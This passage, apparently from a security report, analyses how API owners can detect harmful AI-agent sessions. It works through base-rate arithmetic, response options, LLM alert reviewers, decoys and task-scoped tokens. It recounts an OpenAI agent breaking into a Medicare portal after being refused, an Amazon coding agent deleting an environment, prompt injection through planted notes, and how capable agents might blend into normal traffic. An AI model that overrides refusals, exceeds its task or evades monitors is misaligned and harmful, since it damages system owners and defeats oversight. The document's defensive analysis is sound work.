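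Suppose a share h of sessions is harmful, and a detector has recall r and false positive rate f. Out of N sessions, it correctly flags hrN and wrongly flags (1 − h)fN. Dividing the correct alerts by all the alerts gives the precision:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{hr}{hr + (1-h)f}$$

On Memos, BacAlarm and the built-in controls together had a recall of 98.3%, a false positive rate of 14.7% and a precision of 72.8%. These figures fit the formula only if h is about 29%. A detector that flags everything has a precision equal to h, so this estimate is supported by a cruder method that flagged every sequence in one set of Memos endpoints and had a precision of 28.6%.

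A live service would have far fewer violations. The table keeps the recall at 98.3% and applies the formula to a million sessions.

| Harmful sessions | False positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 286,000 | 14.7% | 281,000 | 105,000 | 73% |
| 100 | 14.7% | 98 | 147,000 | 0.07% |
| 100 | 1% | 98 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 98 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 98 | 100 | 50% |

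At ten minutes each, the 147,000 false alerts would take 24,500 hours to review. Even perfect recall would add only two true alerts. The false positive rate has to fall to about the share of sessions that are harmful before half the alerts are correct.

The Memos test is also weak evidence of what BacAlarm adds to the built-in controls. Yang and colleagues report that those controls alone had 60% recall, no false positives and 96% accuracy, which is possible only if about 10% of the sequences were violations. The two results therefore come from different mixes of traffic. The combined figures also match BacAlarm's own result on one set of Memos endpoints to within 0.1 percentage points.

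The results for Humhub are more consistent. Adding BacAlarm raised recall from 60% to 96% with no false positives. If the test used one set of 500 sequences, as seems likely from the percentages, about 450 were harmless, and zero errors in 450 is consistent with a false positive rate of up to 0.7%. At that rate, a million sessions could still produce over 6,000 false alerts.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) introduced this argument. The base rate is the share of cases that are harmful, and the fallacy is ignoring it when judging an alarm. Axelsson imagined a small computer network that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even if a detector caught all 20 harmful records and wrongly flagged only one harmless record in 100,000, just 66% of its alarms would be correct. If it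 wrongly flagged one in 1,000, about 2% would be correct, and Axelsson expected the person in charge to stop caring about the alarms.

Axelsson's journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), adds evidence from power stations, mills and ships suggesting that most operators would stop trusting an alarm that was wrong half the time. Nobody had tested this in computer security. Axelsson also remarked that an installation would have a serious problem if intrusions made up 30% of its activity, which is close to their share in BacAlarm's Memos test.

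The same problem appears in later work. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector of malicious commands that produced far more false positives than its developers expected. They traced the excess to the base rate. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, writes that it is still unclear what counts as a low false alarm rate.

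Some of the confusion arises because "false-positive rate" can mean either the share of alerts that are false or the share of harmless sessions that are flagged. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on alert review, cites studies with "false-positive rates approaching 99%" and industry reports of 40–45%. The industry figure is a share of alerts, and the 99% presumably is too. A detector can easily be wrong in 99% of its alerts while flagging only 1% of harmless sessions, as the third row of the table shows.

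A buyer should also ask whether a vendor's false-positive rate applies to calls or to sessions. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless calls and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one call in about 3% of the clinic's three-call bookings and 26% of harmless sessions with 30 calls.

### Setting a threshold from costs

A precision of 9% may be dreadful or perfectly acceptable, depending on what a missed session would cost. Let p be the probability that a session is harmful, H the cost of the harm and C the cost of a review. If a review prevents the harm, it is worth doing when

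$$pH > C, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{C}{H}$$

Suppose a review costs $20. The clinic might estimate $100 of harm from misuse of GET /appointments, a tier 1 endpoint, and $10,000 from disclosure of a patient's record through GET /patients/{id}, a tier 3 endpoint. The thresholds are then 20% for the first and 0.2% for the second. A session with a 5% chance of being harmful is worth reviewing if it involves a patient's record, but not if it involves only the appointment list.

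The detector in the table with a false positive rate of 0.1% has a precision of 9%. Its expected harm per alert is about $9 at the lower cost per harmful session and $895 at the higher one, so a $20 review is justified only at the higher cost. At BacAlarm's Memos rates, the expected harm per alert is less than $7 even when each harmful session costs $10,000, so reviewing every alert would cost more than it saved.

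A review that comes too late prevents less. If it stops only half the harm on average, both thresholds double, to 40% and 0.4%.

To apply the rule, the clinic needs the probability that a session is harmful. An anomaly score, such as a robust score of 8.1, measures only how unusual the session is. The clinic can estimate the probability by reviewing a random sample of sessions in each range of scores. If 3 of 100 sampled sessions with scores between 8 and 10 are harmful, the estimate is 3%, which is high enough to justify reviewing patient lookups in that range.

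Small samples are less useful for deciding what to ignore. If none of 100 reviewed sessions is harmful, the true share of harmful sessions could still be 3%, which is 15 times the 0.2% threshold for patient records. Showing that the share is below that threshold would take about 1,500 reviews with no harmful sessions.

The formula also assumes that the clinic has enough reviewers. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) notes that analysts facing an overwhelming number of alerts can often investigate only a few. If the clinic has too few reviewers, it should rank sessions by expected loss, pH, and start with the highest. A 5% chance of a $10,000 harm (an expected loss of $500) comes before an 80% chance of a $100 harm (an expected loss of $80).

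*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection* recommends accepting more false positives, with analysts available to sift them, rather than risking missed attacks. This makes sense for a tier 4 endpoint such as GET /v1/export, but for the appointment list it would waste money and take reviewers away from more serious cases.

Another way to reduce false alarms is to wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" because acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. If the clinic acted only after two flagged sessions in a row, and errors were independent, a false positive rate of 1% would fall to 0.01% for any given pair. But the errors probably wouldn't be independent, because an update to the agent could make many harmless sessions look odd at once. Waiting is also unsuitable for the export, because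 the first call does all the damage.

### Responses to a flagged session

Reviewing a session is only one possible response. The clinic can also interfere with the agent, which has a cost when the session is harmless. If a wrong intervention costs W and a correct one prevents the harm, intervening pays when

$$pH > (1-p)W, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{W}{W+H}$$

Blocking a genuine booking might cost the clinic $50 in staff time and lost business. The clinic should then block a booking if the probability that it isn't genuine is at least 33% for a $100 harm, or 0.5% for a $10,000 harm. Asking the patient to confirm might cost only $1, which lowers the threshold for a $100 harm to 1%. The clinic can therefore use milder responses on weaker evidence.

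Responses also affect agents differently from people. Software may repeat a refused request within milliseconds, and an agent stopped halfway through a task may leave it in a bad state. Suppose a patient needs a blood test on Monday and a consultation on Wednesday, and the agent has booked only the first when the clinic responds:

| Response | If the agent retries | The unfinished task |
|---|---|---|
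| Log | The log grows | The agent books the consultation as usual |
| Slow down | Refused calls pile up unless the agent waits | Another patient may take the slot |
| Ask for confirmation | The patient may get the same question repeatedly | The booking waits for an answer |
| Narrow or revoke the token | Calls fail, and the agent may request a new token | The patient has a blood test but no consultation |
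| Block | Every call fails | The same, until staff finish or undo the task |

**Logging** here means keeping extra detail, such as request and reply bodies, for the rest of the session. It can't prevent harm, but it suits new detectors, whose false positive rate on live traffic the clinic doesn't yet know, because a false positive won't break a harmless task.

**Slowing the agent down** limits the damage while someone investigates. With a limit of one record a minute, the agent that read 2,000 records in an hour after a planted instruction would have read only 60, and its normal rate of 30 an hour would still be allowed. The gateway can refuse excess calls with a 429 and a Retry-After header, which gives the number of seconds to wait. An agent that ignores the header may keep retrying, and it may never get through if the gateway counts refused calls towards the limit.

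Delaying a reply is riskier than refusing a call. If the gateway holds a POST /appointments request for 30 seconds and the agent's software times out after ten, the software may resend the request, and the clinic could end up with two bookings. A common remedy is to give both attempts the same identifier, so that the server books only once.

**Asking the principal to confirm** works best when the question doesn't pass through the agent, because a hijacked agent could answer it itself or describe the action misleadingly. The clinic could text the patient the details, such as "Consultation, Wednesday at 10?", and hold the slot for a few minutes. It should treat retries as the same pending request, since someone who receives five identical questions may approve the next one without reading it. Confirmation doesn't help when the patient is the one misusing the agent.

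**Narrowing a token** removes some of its permissions. Without "appointments:write", the agent can still answer questions from the patient's record but can't make bookings. It may try other endpoints after being refused, so the clinic should keep watching the session. **Revoking** the token ends all access, but not always immediately. If the API checks the token's signature without contacting the authorisation server, the token keeps working until it expires. The agent's software may also respond to a 401 by fetching a new token, so the authorisation server has to refuse that request too.

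**Blocking** can apply to a call, a session or the whole agent. Blocking the clinic's service account would stop one bad session but would also cut off every other patient, so the clinic should use the narrowest block that contains the harm. The reply to a blocked call should tell the agent's software that the refusal is final and that it should hand the task to staff. The reply need not say which rule the session broke, because that would help an attacker avoid the rule.

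In their work with companies, Yang and colleagues often start with warnings or temporary rate limits and block only if the suspicious behaviour persists. They typically apply BacAlarm only to security-critical APIs, which limits overhead and false alarms. Starting with a warning or rate limit is reasonable for repeated bookings, which staff can cancel, but the clinic should block suspicious calls to GET /v1/export from the start.

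### How fast a reviewer has to be

The agent that read 2,000 records in an hour read one every 1.8 seconds. If a person took ten minutes to review the alert, the agent would read another 333 records in that time. If the alert arrived overnight and waited eight hours, the agent could copy all 5,000 records before anyone reviewed it.

An ordinary booking takes seconds, so human review will usually start after it has finished. That delay matters much less for a wrong booking, which staff can still cancel, than for a disclosed record.

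The clinic can have software apply a limit or hold at once and a person decide later whether to lift it, extend it or repair an unfinished task. The hold needs a time limit and a default outcome. If nobody reviews a held booking within ten minutes, the clinic could let it proceed, but a held export should stay blocked.

### Language models as alert reviewers

A language model can review an alert in seconds, and staff shortages make this attractive. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) puts the worldwide shortage of security workers at nearly four million. The published tests of this approach use general security alerts, not records of agents' API calls, but they show some of the mistakes to expect.

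*From Noise to Signal* (Henshaw and Karmakar, August 2026) compared three small open models with two established tools: Wazuh, which raises alerts when events match fixed rules, and OpenSearch's detector, which looks for statistical changes. The paper describes its data as "endpoint-specific", but there an endpoint is a computer, not an API operation. The test had 75 scenarios of people or programs logging in, of which 51 were anomalous, including 20 borderline cases.

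| Detector | Anomalies caught (of 51) | Borderline cases caught (of 20) | Normal scenarios flagged (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45 | 16 | 2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 35 | 11 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 16 | 5 | 0 |
| Wazuh | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| OpenSearch | 13 | 3 | 0 |

The comparison favours the language models because they received written summaries and seven cues to look for. One summary, for example, described several failed logins followed by a success from the same address. Wazuh and OpenSearch worked from the log data, without anyone pointing out the pattern first. Henshaw and Karmakar acknowledge that they can't tell whether the models' reasoning caused the improvement, since they didn't repeat the test without the cues.

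GPT-OSS gave only 22 of its 75 answers in the required format, and 29 in each of two repeat runs. It had no false positives, but this is mostly an artefact of the scoring. The reported figures imply that it gave valid answers for just 5 of the 24 normal scenarios and was marked correct on the other 19 anyway. When the model's answer to an alert is unusable, the clinic should send the alert to a person instead of treating it as dismissed.

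Llama's false positive rate was 8.3%, but the test had only 24 normal scenarios, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 1% to 27%. If Llama checked a million sessions of which 100 were harmful, a rate of 8.3% would mean about 83,000 false alerts and a precision of 0.1%. It would be more useful as a second stage. If it reviewed only the 98 true and 1,000 false alerts from the detector with a false positive rate of 0.1%, and its own rates stayed the same, it would keep 87 true alerts and 83 false ones, raising the precision from 9% to 51%. This would take about half an hour at Llama's average of 1.86 seconds per scenario, while people spending ten minutes on each alert would take 183 hours.

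That calculation assumes the two stages make unrelated mistakes. In practice, both may well flag the same unusual but harmless sessions, so the improvement would probably be smaller.

Larger models have done better in some tests. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 recognised all 30 false alerts and four of five true ones in a public set of network traffic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised 27 of the false alerts and four of the true ones, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini recognised 14 of the false alerts. Five true alerts are too few to measure recall, and missing one attack in five would be a serious failure for a high-tier endpoint.

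The largest of these tests also gave the models a more realistic task. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) replayed four days of company logs and gave agents 1,247 alerts, 225 of them related to attacks. The agents had to search the logs for evidence before dismissing each alert or passing it to an analyst. They missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts, depending on which of five common methods they used to organise their reasoning.

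Many of the errors came from empty searches. When an agent searched for surrounding activity and found nothing, four of the five approaches dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts, although the agent may only have searched in the wrong place. Asking the model to review its own decisions introduced more errors than it corrected. One review method corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong, and another corrected 25 but made 132 wrong.

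Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, which divides the work among several agents. One proposes a decision, another challenges it without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a third settles the dispute, requiring stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and passed 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. The reported scores imply that it escalated about 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts, a false positive rate of 1.2%.

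But the benchmark is easier than these results suggest. Two rules about failed web requests produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules and dismissing the rest would catch 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false positives, slightly better than AIDA. The agents didn't know this about the rules, so their failures are still informative. But the test barely measures whether they can separate harmful from harmless alerts of the same type, which the clinic would need to do for two similar calls to GET /patients/{id}.

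If an attacker plants an instruction in an appointment note, it could mislead both the clinic's support agent and the model that reviews the agent's session. The clinic can reduce this risk by giving the reviewing model the call records and field labels without the free text, and by requiring a person's approval before that model can lift a block on a high-tier endpoint.

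## When every call is valid in form

Suppose a reviewer at the clinic opens an alert and finds one log line, which shows that the support agent called GET /patients/4812 at 14:05 and received a 200. The call was valid in form because the credential was genuine, the agent is allowed to use that endpoint, and the patient number was well formed. But the agent had no reason to access patient 4812's record that afternoon.

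### Four causes behind one log line

At least four different events could have produced that line, and each needs a different remedy.

| Cause | What happened | What the clinic should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | A note the agent read told it to fetch the record | Delete the note and find every session that read it |
| Stolen token | Someone copied the agent's credential into another program | Revoke the credential |
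| Agent exceeding its task | Asked to find patient 4821 an earlier slot, the agent looked for a booking it could move | Change its instructions and permissions |
| Slow extraction | Someone is taking a few records a day | Search months of old logs |

The wrong remedy can leave the problem in place. If the clinic revokes the credential after a prompt injection, the agent will get a new one and may read the same note again. The causes can also overlap. A thief with a stolen token may extract data slowly, so a slow pace doesn't reveal the motive.

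An agent can exceed its task without any attacker. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems that escape human control, describes a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business that was asked to make a routine change. The agent chose to delete and rebuild the whole environment as the most efficient method, which caused a 13-hour outage. It had legitimate access throughout, and no standard security alarm went off.

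One expert interviewed for the study said that defenders can observe only behaviour, never goals. An API owner sees even less, because the log contains only the behaviour that reached the API.

### The ceiling on recall

There is a mathematical limit on what any detector can do with call records alone. Let P(x) be the probability that a harmless session leaves the record x, and Q(x) the probability that a harmful session does. The record is everything the detector receives about the session, such as endpoints, parameters, times and response codes. The total variation distance between P and Q is

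$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x \lvert Q(x)-P(x)\rvert = \max_A\,\bigl[Q(A)-P(A)\bigr]$$

where A can be any set of records. The distance is 0 if harmful and harmless sessions leave every record equally often, and 1 if no record could come from both.

A detector amounts to a choice of which records to flag. If it flags the set A, its recall is Q(A) and its false positive rate is P(A). No set has a larger difference than the maximum, so

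$$\text{recall} - \text{false positive rate} \le d$$

Flagging some records at random doesn't get around this, because it only averages over several choices of A.

Here is an example in which the detector receives only the number of patient records read in a session:

| Patient records read | Harmless sessions | Harmful sessions | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 37% | −3 |
| 2 | 35% | 33% | −2 |
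| 3 | 15% | 17% | +2 |
| 4 or more | 10% | 13% | +3 |

The sizes of the differences add up to 10 percentage points, and d is half of that, or 0.05. At a false positive rate of 1%, recall can be at most 6%. At best, the detector would flag about one of the clinic's 20 harmful sessions a month, along with 100 harmless ones.

In this case, the detector's recall would be even lower than 6%. Sessions with four or more records are the most suspicious group, but they are only 1.3 times as common among harmful sessions as among harmless ones. To keep the false positive rate at 1%, the detector could flag only one in ten of them, which gives a recall of 1.3%. Recall would reach 6% only if the difference were concentrated in one feature, such as an odd parameter, that appears in 6% of harmful sessions and 1% of harmless ones.

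The limit applies to a robust score, a neural network and a language model that reads the log. A better model can get closer to the limit but can't raise it, because its output depends only on the record. The clinic can't calculate its limit because it has found too few harmful sessions to know how often they produce each record.

A labelled test gives a lower bound on d for its sessions. If the earlier reconstruction of its test set is right, TraceAegis caught about 96% of the clinic triage agent's abnormal runs and wrongly flagged about 3% of the normal ones, so d was at least about 0.93 in that test. Those abnormal runs left very different records from the normal ones, so we can infer little from the result about harmful sessions that resemble harmless ones.

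An attacker who knows what normal sessions look like can make d small, but doing so slows the copying. Someone who reads one extra record in ten of the clinic's sessions each day would barely change the distribution, but would need 500 days to copy all 5,000 records.

### Longer histories and knowledge of the task

The ceiling depends on how much activity the record covers. Suppose the odd parameter appears in 6% of harmful sessions and 1% of harmless ones, and the detector examines 100 sessions from each caller instead of one. A harmful caller then averages six sessions with the parameter, and a harmless caller averages one. If the sessions are independent, flagging every caller with five or more such sessions gives a recall of 72% and a false positive rate of 0.3%, even though the parameter is still a weak signal in any single session.

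A history has to be fairly long before it helps this much. For n independent sessions, the distance is at most

$$d_n \le 1-(1-d)^n$$

With d = 0.05 and ten sessions, that is 0.40, so recall at a 1% false positive rate can't exceed 41%. Most of the clinic's patients would take years to produce ten sessions. A long history also gives a slow-moving attacker time to shift the baseline.

Attackers can undo the whole gain by spreading their calls over several identities. If the 100 harmful sessions come from 100 callers that the clinic can't link, each caller has one harmful session, and the ceiling for judging any of them is back at 0.05. Adding up the month's traffic hardly helps. In 10,000 harmless sessions, about 100 would have the unusual parameter, give or take 10. Replacing 100 of those sessions with harmful ones would raise the expected number by five, well within the usual variation.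 Even if the clinic noticed the rise, it wouldn't know which callers were responsible.

A history therefore gives more protection when the identity it belongs to is hard to get. An account tied to a verified patient is harder to get than a network address, which is cheap to rent.

Knowing the assigned task can raise the ceiling much faster. In the log, GET /patients/4812 and GET /patients/4821 look equally normal. Suppose the detector is also given the number of the patient the agent is serving, and that the number in the call differs from it in 2% of harmless sessions, mostly because parents are booking for children, and in 90% of harmful ones. The distance is then at least 0.90 − 0.02 = 0.88. Extra information can never lower the ceiling, because a detector can ignore it.

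Even a distance of 0.88 does not guarantee useful alerts. If 20 of 10,000 sessions were harmful, flagging every mismatch would produce 18 correct alerts and 200 false ones. If a list of parents and carers reduced the harmless mismatches to 0.1%, there would be about ten false alerts.

### The Salesloft Drift thefts

The data thefts from users of Drift in August 2025 show how many signs of theft valid calls can leave. Drift is a chat product from Salesloft that answers visitors to company websites. Many companies that used Drift had given it an OAuth token for their Salesforce accounts, where they keep customer records. Thieves obtained these tokens and used them to copy data from the accounts.

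Google's threat researchers reported on 26 August that the thefts ran from 8 August to at least 18 August, and that the thieves searched the copied data for passwords and for access keys to other services. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the application's tokens on 20 August. Google later said that more than 700 organisations might have lost data. Consistent with Google's account, Salesforce said that the thieves had come in through the application's connection and not through a vulnerability in its platform.

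The servers had every formal reason to accept these calls. The tokens were genuine, and the customers had given Drift permission to read the data. Yet Google's account lists several signs that a monitor could have checked:

- Requests came from exit points of the Tor anonymity network and from rented cloud servers.
- The User-Agent header named general-purpose tools, including a common Python library.
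- Queries counted the records of each type, and large exports followed.
- The thieves deleted their query jobs afterwards, although the logs survived.

A commercial integration presumably sends its calls from a fairly stable set of servers running the same software, so the first two signs should have stood out against a baseline for that one application. But they resulted from how these thieves happened to work, and another group could avoid them. The volume of exported data is a more reliable sign because the purpose of the theft was to copy data, though a large export would be harder to notice if an integration regularly copied whole tables for legitimate reasons. Neither company published figures for Drift's normal traffic, so outsiders can't work out how well any particular detection rule would have worked.

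The records of the thefts differed from ordinary ones in several ways at once, so the ceiling was probably not the obstacle here. Calls continued for at least ten days because nobody acted on the differences soon enough.

The case also complicates the point about spreading calls over identities. Each customer could examine only its own account, where one token was misused, but Salesforce ran the platform and could in principle have looked for the same unfamiliar client across hundreds of accounts. Bollinger and colleagues describe this problem for AI services that have access to many client organisations. A fault can spread to every client, but no client can compare its traffic with the others', and the vendor doesn't have to disclose what it finds.

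### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a web portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agency that runs the portal, Services Australia, did not notice. The government learned of the access from OpenAI in September.

The Australian government and OpenAI agree on the outline of the incident. Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet opened a rapid review on 24 September, and its *Terms of Reference* attribute the incident to a non-public OpenAI model that was carrying out an internet research task. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) admits that the company's models accessed Australian government websites in ways they were not authorised to, during internal training and evaluation. The agent had been researching public spending on medicine. No published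 account mentions a planted instruction or a stolen credential, so this looks like an agent exceeding its task.

The most detailed timeline is in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. Dates are in Australian Eastern Standard Time.

| Date | Event | Days since access |
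|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 a.m. | The agent gains access to the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI documents the incident after reviewing past runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia finds the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability | 88 |

Other accounts, such as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, give the date as 18 June. The difference is probably due to time zones, because 4 a.m. on 19 June in Canberra was late morning on 18 June in San Francisco.

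#### What remains unsettled

It is unclear which system first refused the agent. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said blocks were telling the agent "no" and it found a way around them, according to the Cyprus Mail. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the agent first used the Medicare portal normally, then broke in after the portal refused it some information. In the later timeline, the agent failed to get non-public data from a different body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, before it turned to Medicare.

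The source of the refusals matters for detection. If the Medicare portal refused several requests, Services Australia had a warning in its own log. If the important refusals came from the institute, the Services Australia log could have begun with ordinary requests and contained no sign that the agent had just failed elsewhere.

The accounts also differ on how many sites the agents misused. In September, Marles called the contact with three other government sites "entirely normal". OpenAI's apology, four days later, refers to unauthorised access to "websites", in the plural. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* reports that the incident also affected other federal and state data repositories. According to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026), the premier of New South Wales said an OpenAI agent had accessed a research database at the state's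 crime statistics office, one of the three sites Marles had mentioned. Marles was therefore probably wrong to describe the contact with all three as normal.

There is less disagreement about the data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, and Marles says the portal holds only aggregate statistics. The two statements support each other, but the government has not published the forensic evidence.

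#### Which calls were valid in form

The portal was open to the public, so nobody needed a credential to use it. The calls fall into three groups:

| Calls | Valid in form? |
|---|---|
| Ordinary requests for published statistics | Yes |
| Requests for information that a site refused | No, since the caller had no permission for that information |
| Requests that reached internal files | Almost certainly not |

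OpenAI's email to Services Australia is the best evidence on the last group. According to the email, the model got the server to carry out instructions through the public reporting interface, without an account or password. The model read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. A reporting service exists to return statistics, so requests that made it create a file were outside what its public interface was supposed to accept, even if the software accepted them.

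The Medicare case is therefore not a clear example of misuse through valid calls. A specification of the portal's permitted inputs, or a rule that checked whether its replies contained statistics, might well have detected the agent. Services Australia has not published the logs, so we can't tell how visible the requests were. The time of the requests would have been a poor clue, since researchers abroad have good reason to use a public portal at 4 a.m. Canberra time.

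Albanese said the investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect the access, but the public still has no answer. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations on 10 November but withheld the full report. Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. The Department of Home Affairs has also ordered a stocktake of government systems, due by March 2027, to find configuration weaknesses that agents could exploit. The order suggests officials at least partly blame old systems. The portal was an old system, and the minister responsible has asked for its data to move to the government's current platform.

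### The experts' case for anomaly detection, and their doubts

Bollinger and colleagues published their study four days after the agent entered the Medicare portal, before anyone had reported the entry. The study draws on 14 interviews with specialists in fields such as AI security, cybersecurity operations and open-source intelligence. It concludes that anomaly detection is the most practical way to apply its ideas about AI behaviour, and calls this the expert consensus.

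That consensus rests on the three people interviewed for the chapter on behaviour. One of them, an AI safety researcher, argued that anomaly detection is the best available way to find a threat nobody has seen before, because it needs a description of normal behaviour rather than of the attack. The argument is good, but the researcher added that a sufficiently advanced AI could blend into normal behaviour. In terms of the ceiling, such an AI would bring d close to zero.

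The strongest doubt came from an engineer who had worked on detection. Of years of attempts to flag abnormal server and browser behaviour automatically, the engineer said, "we never really succeeded at that." Hand-written rules for known attacks had worked better. Another interviewee, who builds AI products, thought looking for technical differences between agents and people was futile, and recommended monitoring agents the same way as human attackers. The study also reports separate advice to focus on whether an agent's outputs are bad.

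These positions can be reconciled. A rule written for a known attack can have a very low false positive rate, which makes its alerts worth reading, but it can only be written after someone has been attacked. Google's list of Drift indicators is a set of such rules. It helped customers search their logs after the thefts, but it would not have helped the first victim. An anomaly detector for the application might have helped that victim, if the warning had not been lost among its other alerts.

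All three experts interviewed about behaviour distrusted timing as evidence, because a capable system could keep human hours or might have no reason to work differently. They put more trust in what an AI system produces. The signs they favoured were doing far more than a task requires and using great sophistication for a trivial goal. The Medicare agent arguably showed both, since it read program files and created a file on a government server while looking up spending statistics. Nobody has tested these judgements, however. Bollinger and colleagues note that security teams do not usually record whether an attack involved AI, so there is hardly any data to test them with.

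Interpreting either of the favoured signs also requires knowing the agent's task. Ten patient lookups may be too many for booking one appointment but too few for recalling everyone due a vaccination.

### Comparing calls with the declared task

Bollinger and colleagues express this dependence as p(v | π, θ), a formula from research on evaluating AI systems. It is the probability of a behaviour v, given the observable context π and the system's hidden properties θ. A defender can't measure θ but can record more of π, and the assigned task is one of its most useful parts.

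At the clinic, the agent's software could start each session by sending the gateway a declaration that the task is a booking for patient 4821 and should need one record and one new appointment. The gateway would compare each call with the declaration. A call to GET /patients/4812 would fail at once, regardless of the baseline, because it requests a different patient's record.

The best evidence for such checks in API traffic comes from TraceAegis, the system by Liu and colleagues. On the triage agent, it caught nearly all the runs whose calls came in a familiar order but had the wrong content, such as a wrong department. It didn't need the agent's prompt because the agent passes the patient's symptoms to a tool, so part of the task reaches the gateway as an ordinary input.

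That is encouraging, but the symptoms reach the gateway through the agent. If a planted instruction led the agent to report symptoms that fitted the wrong department, the calls would be consistent and the check would pass. A declaration written by the agent would be unreliable for the same reason. The clinic should have ordinary software write the declaration from the patient's login and chosen task, before the agent reads any notes or messages that an attacker could have planted.

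Vague requests from patients are a harder problem. "Can you sort out my appointments?" might justify one booking or several cancellations. The clinic could ask the patient to choose from a short menu, which gives a clear declaration but makes the agent less convenient. It could also have a language model interpret the request, as AlignmentCheck does, but most of that monitor's alerts would be false at realistic attack rates.

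### Tokens limited to one task

The clinic can also write the task into the credential. A delegated token already names the patient and the agent. An OAuth extension, RFC 9396, lets the authorisation server add details about what the token permits:

```
"authorization_details": [
  {"type": "patient-record", "actions": ["read"],
   "identifier": "4821"},
  {"type": "booking", "actions": ["create"], "limit": 1}
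]
```

The clinic would define the "limit" field itself. If the token also expires after ten minutes, it is useful for little beyond one booking.

The main benefit is that the API can refuse calls outside the task that would previously have been valid in form. If an agent follows a planted instruction to read 2,000 records, it gets one record and then a refusal, which is a clear alarm. A harmful session must either stay within its narrow permissions, where it can do less damage, or trigger a logged refusal, which harmless sessions rarely do.

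A stolen token is also much less useful, because someone who wanted all 5,000 records would need 5,000 tokens. This approach would have suited Drift less well, because an integration that synchronises customer records needs wide access for a long time. For such programs, OAuth has other extensions that tie a token to a private key held by the client, so a copied token doesn't work unless the thief has the key as well.

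Narrow tokens require someone to decide what permissions each kind of task needs, and a permission that is too tight will break legitimate sessions. The authorisation server must determine the task from the patient's login and choices, because if the agent could request its own permissions, a planted instruction could cause it to request too many. A narrow token also can't prevent misuse of the data it covers. For example, an agent could legitimately read patient 4821's record and then send it to a stranger.

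For the Medicare portal, tokens would have made no difference unless Services Australia had first closed the service to anonymous visitors.

### Decoy endpoints and decoy records

A decoy is an endpoint or record that no legitimate caller has a reason to use. Once the clinic has switched off GET /v1/export, it could keep the path, refuse every call to it and raise an alarm each time. The path has appeared in old code and documentation, so an intruder might well try it.

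Decoys add a difference between harmful and harmless records. If 5% of harmful sessions touch the decoy and harmless sessions never do, the distance d is at least 0.05. That is as small as the distance in the earlier example, but here the detector can reach 5% recall with no false alarms. The clinic would get about one alert a month, and it would be worth responding to immediately.

A well-meaning agent that guesses at endpoints could cause a false alarm by calling a decoy at an obvious path such as POST /cancel. The clinic should give the decoy a path that such an agent is unlikely to guess, and keep the decoy out of the agent's list of tools.

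Decoy records are better suited to slow extraction. Suppose the clinic adds 50 invented patients to its 5,000 real ones. Someone who copies 100 records at random has about a 63% chance of hitting at least one of them:

$$1-\left(1-\frac{50}{5050}\right)^{100} \approx 0.63$$

The chance of reading a decoy patient record is the same whether the copying takes an hour or a year, and whether the calls come from one identity or a hundred. Thresholds miss this kind of attacker because each count stays small, but a single read of a decoy is enough to set off the alarm. The clinic would have to exclude the decoys from its own reminders and statistics, or its nightly script would set off the alarm on every run. A mistyped patient number could also match a decoy, though rarely.

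A decoy patient record gives no protection when an agent opens real patient 4812's file by mistake, because the agent never opens the decoy.

Careful intruders may avoid decoys too. A cybersecurity director told Bollinger and colleagues that an agent working inside an institution would first map the security tools, which he called "digital landmines", and then use only approved tools. He expected the most visible signs to be calls to endpoints that nobody normally used, or unfamiliar routes within a short time. The first sign supports using decoys, but it is one person's forecast. A decoy's value depends on how often real intruders would touch it, which the clinic would have to estimate by hiring testers who don't know where the decoys are.

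### Joining the operator's logs to the API owner's

An operator's logs can distinguish causes that look the same to the API's owner. If the agent's log contains the planted note, the cause was a prompt injection. If the log contains no tool call to match the API request, somebody else probably used the token. If it shows that the model chose an improper way to fulfil a legitimate request, the agent exceeded its task. Joining the agent's log to the API's log helps least with slow extraction by a user, because each conversation may look as ordinary as the calls it produced.

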